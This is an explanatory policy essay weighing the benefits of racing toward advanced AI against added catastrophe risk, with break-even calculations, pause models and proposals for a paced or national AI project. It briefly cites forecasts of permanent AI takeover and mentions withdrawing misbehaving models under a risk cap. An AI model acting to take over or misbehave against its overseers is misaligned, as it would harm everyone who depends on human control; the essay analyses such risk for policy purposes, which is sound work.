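Suppose racing brings advanced AI one year sooner, and AI raises the average American's income by $5,000 a year. The extra year is worth $5,000 a person, so the break-even is 5,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.05 percentage points. If AI is worth $50,000 a year to each person, the break-even is 0.5 points. These illustrative amounts equal about 6 and 59 percent of current output per person.

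AI might also save lives. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 3,094,593 American deaths in 2025. Its headline rate of 689 deaths per 100,000 people is adjusted for age to make years comparable. Its figures for each age group imply an unadjusted rate of about 905 per 100,000, or 0.9 percent. If AI halved the unadjusted rate, getting AI a year sooner would lower the average person's chance of dying by 0.45 percentage points. That adds 0.45 percentage points to the break-even, whatever the value of a life, because the trade is between one risk of death and another.

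The totals are therefore 0.50 points with the small income gain and 0.95 with the large one. They are in the same range as the 0.6 points implied by Jones's earlier model of growth and extinction risk.

### Changing one assumption at a time

| Assumption | Break-even with a $5,000 gain | Break-even with a $50,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case, with half the death rate | 0.50 points | 0.95 points |
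| Racing causes only half the speed-up | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Extra income is worth less to richer people | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Deaths count by years of life lost | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Americans get the benefits, the whole world bears the risk | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Future generations triple the loss | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The second row applies if a well-funded programme without a rival would have saved six of the twelve months.

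For the third row, Jones assumes that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so on that assumption a $50,000 rise is worth about $26,000 in today's terms. A $5,000 rise loses very little of its value.

A defender of racing could object that AI may raise growth year after year, so the benefit of a head start would be permanent. If growth rose from 2 to 10 percent a year, people who got AI a year sooner would stay about 8 percent richer. With Jones's assumptions, including a discount rate of about 1 percent, that lead is worth roughly $40,000, because most of the gains reach people who are already rich. If each doubling of income instead added the same amount of well-being, the lead would be worth about $140,000 over 40 years. The break-even would then be 1.4 points before counting any gain in health,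 which is the best case for racing on income alone.

Counting deaths by years of life lost lowers the break-even because a catastrophe would kill people of all ages, while 57 percent of Americans who died in 2025 were 75 or older. The table assumes that people lose an average of 14 years of life in an ordinary death and 40 in a catastrophe. Bostrom would reject this adjustment if AI could restore old people to youthful health, since an 80-year-old who died just before such AI arrived would lose as much as a child. In that case, the break-even would stay at the full 0.45 points. Even perfect medicine could not add more than about 0.9 points for each year saved, because only the people who die during a delay would miss it.

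Averages also hide a conflict between generations. Halving the death rate for one year would be worth about 0.06 percentage points of risk to an American aged 25 to 34, and about 2 points to one aged 75 to 84. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want AI soon, so giving priority to the worst-off favours speed. Many old people also care about their grandchildren, who lose less by waiting, though the grandchildren care about them too.

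The whole-world row weights every life equally. The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States, so the break-even falls by a factor of about 24 if only Americans gain from the earlier date. If people abroad gain in proportion to their incomes, and a government values their lives in the same proportion, the break-even from income does not change.

To include future generations, Jones adds one generation the size of today's population and counts each life in it as worth twice the remaining life of an average adult. Losing both generations is then three times as bad as losing today's alone, so the break-even falls to a third of its earlier value. The calculation leaves out anything later generations would gain from having AI a year sooner.

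### When delay adds risk

All these figures assume that racing is more dangerous than going slower, which is false if researchers learn too little during a delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan gives the condition for a short pause to help. Each month of pause changes the cumulative hazard by:

Net reduction = (m × A) − w

Here m is the safety knowledge researchers add in a month, A is the later hazard this knowledge reduces, and w is the hazard of running existing models for another month. If A is 1.0 and w is 0.01, the pause helps only if each month of research removes more than 1 percent of the later hazard. Gan's main scenario assumes about 8.6 percent.

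Delay helps less when AI improves very quickly. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, if the dangerous period lasts eighteen months at racing speed, a month of delay removes 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard through learning and adds 2.6 through exposure. If the same total danger falls within nine months, the figures are 11.0 and 6.4, so the net reduction drops from 8.2 points to 4.6. People who expect a sudden jump in capability often give it as a reason for caution, but such a jump also makes each month of waiting more dangerous.

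Politics could also make a delay harmful. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. A badly written rule could make companies spend their effort on paperwork instead of on reducing risk.

### Comparing the break-even with published scenarios

The 75 percent risk in Gan's main scenario is the chance of permanent AI takeover given in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. *How to pace the US frontier* proposes an alternative in which outside assessors with access to each company estimate the danger and the government caps it. The forecasters think this could reduce the risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. They think American pacing alone could gain "at most a year or so". The reduction in risk of 35 percentage points is 37 times the higher break-even.

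Only part of that reduction would come from delay, because the cap would also encourage companies to withdraw misbehaving models and use safer but more expensive designs. Gan's estimate of 28 points for the first year of delay is not independent confirmation, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause would reproduce the forecasters' 40 percent. Both results therefore rest largely on the judgement of one group, which calls itself highly uncertain.

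The comparison also holds at some starting risks well below 75 percent. In Gan's lower case, which starts at 25 percent, the first month of delay lowers the risk by about 1.3 percentage points, more than the higher break-even for a whole year. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, as in one of Bostrom's examples, a year of delay lowers it by 2 points.

If the starting risk is 5 percent, a year's delay would have to remove 10 to 19 percent of that risk to be worthwhile. If the starting risk is 1 percent, the delay would have to remove between half and nearly all of it. On these figures, someone who defends racing must believe either that the starting risk is about 1 percent or less, or that another year of work would reduce it very little. Believing that AI will bring great benefits is not enough, because most of those benefits would still arrive, just a year later.

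The defender of racing can also argue that delay helps rivals. Suppose a year's delay raised the chance that an authoritarian state won the race by 5 percentage points, and that this outcome was a tenth as bad as everyone dying. Racing would then avoid a loss equivalent to 0.5 percentage points of extinction risk, which would roughly double the lower break-even figure. The 5 points and the tenth are both invented, and the tenth is mostly a moral judgement.

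The AI Futures Project expects the loss from the first year of pacing to be smaller than this, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. American companies could also use the pause to protect their models from theft. A second year without an agreement would be much harder to defend against the argument from rivals.

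### Paying for safety

A government might also let companies race and spend more on safety. Jones compares this spending with what Americans gave up during the COVID-19 pandemic, which was nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, which could happen in ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. Jones calculates that Americans should spend 15.8 percent of output every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of output, though it is zero in a third of them.

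The main result is inconsistent with the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to include the safety gained from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one. With all ten years of lost consumption included, the first dollar buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations appear to have the same problem.

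The conclusion changes at higher estimates of the risk. At 5 percent, which is close to the median in some surveys of AI researchers, the corrected calculation justifies spending about 8 percent of output a year. Jones's broader point, that ordinary safety policy can justify very large sums without counting future generations, therefore holds if the risk is several percent, but not in his own main example.

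We can then compare safety spending and delay by cost. A year's delay costs $95,000 a person in the higher case above, slightly more than a year's output. In Jones's example, spending a year's output on safety removes a quarter of the total risk. If delay removes more than a quarter for about the same cost, it is the better value. Nobody has measured how much either one would reduce the risk.

### Will AI overbuilding leave useful assets?

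Ben Thompson hoped that an AI bubble would leave behind power stations and chip factories, as the dot-com boom left behind fibre. His hope depends mainly on premise 3, that what happened with fibre will happen with AI. That premise holds for power supply and some buildings, but not for most chips, and companies spend most of the money on chips.

A generous estimate shows how much added risk the side benefits could justify. Brookings projected spending of $10.3 trillion by 2032. If a fifth of that bought long-lasting assets, and Americans received all of them for nothing, each person would gain about $6,000, and the break-even increase in risk would be 0.06 percentage points. If steadier investment would have produced three quarters of the same assets, racing would add only $1,500 a person, and the break-even would fall to 0.015 points, or about 1 in 6,700. This estimate is still generous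 because it ignores the investors' losses.

The claim is also a weak objection to pacing, because a limit on training more capable models need not stop anyone from building data centres. The AI Futures Project suggests a rule that would make companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, most of which they would have to publish. They would still need the buildings and electricity. Investors might put in less money if they expected slower progress, but the loss would be at most the $6,000 already counted. The claim is therefore a reasonable defence of heavy investment but gives almost no support to hurrying the most dangerous research.

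### Would a national AI project repeat Apollo's benefits?

Chessen and Martell propose a programme on the scale of Apollo, which is a weaker precedent. Kantor and Whalley found that Apollo had only modest economic effects, so premise 1 gives the proposal little support. Premise 2 holds in a limited sense, since Congress did pay for the Moon landing because of rivalry. The proposal depends mostly on premise 3, because Chessen and Martell expect their programme to do better than Apollo by funding education, energy and research that companies neglect.

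Suppose they are right, and every dollar returns $13.30, Jones and Summers's baseline estimate for research in general. A programme of $100 billion a year would cost each American about $290 a year and bring a net gain of about $3,600 a person for each year it ran. An increase in the risk of catastrophe of 0.036 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,800, for each year of the programme would cancel that gain. Even with a return that Apollo probably never approached, the side benefits could justify only a very small increase in that risk.

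Premise 4 therefore matters most, and it depends on how the government would run the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) warns that a project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. It recommends risk thresholds beyond which work must stop, and a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models. A project with these safeguards could be safer than several competing American companies, particularly if it replaced them, but it could also lead China to speed up.

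The education and energy parts of the plan would be useful even without a race to build AGI. If Congress would fund them only as part of a race, supporters can count them as benefits of racing. But they must still show that the whole programme adds less risk than the break-even level.

### Questions to ask of any such claim

1. What is the best feasible alternative, and how much later would the same benefit arrive?
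2. Did rivalry produce the benefit, or would money and a guaranteed buyer have been enough?
3. Does the benefit depend on the dangerous part of the work, or could people have it anyway?
4. How much is the earlier date worth per person, after subtracting transfers from investors to customers?
5. What added risk would cancel that gain, and who would bear it?
6. What could researchers learn during a delay, and what dangers would continue in the meantime?
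7. If the estimate of the risk turns out to be too low, could anyone repair the damage?
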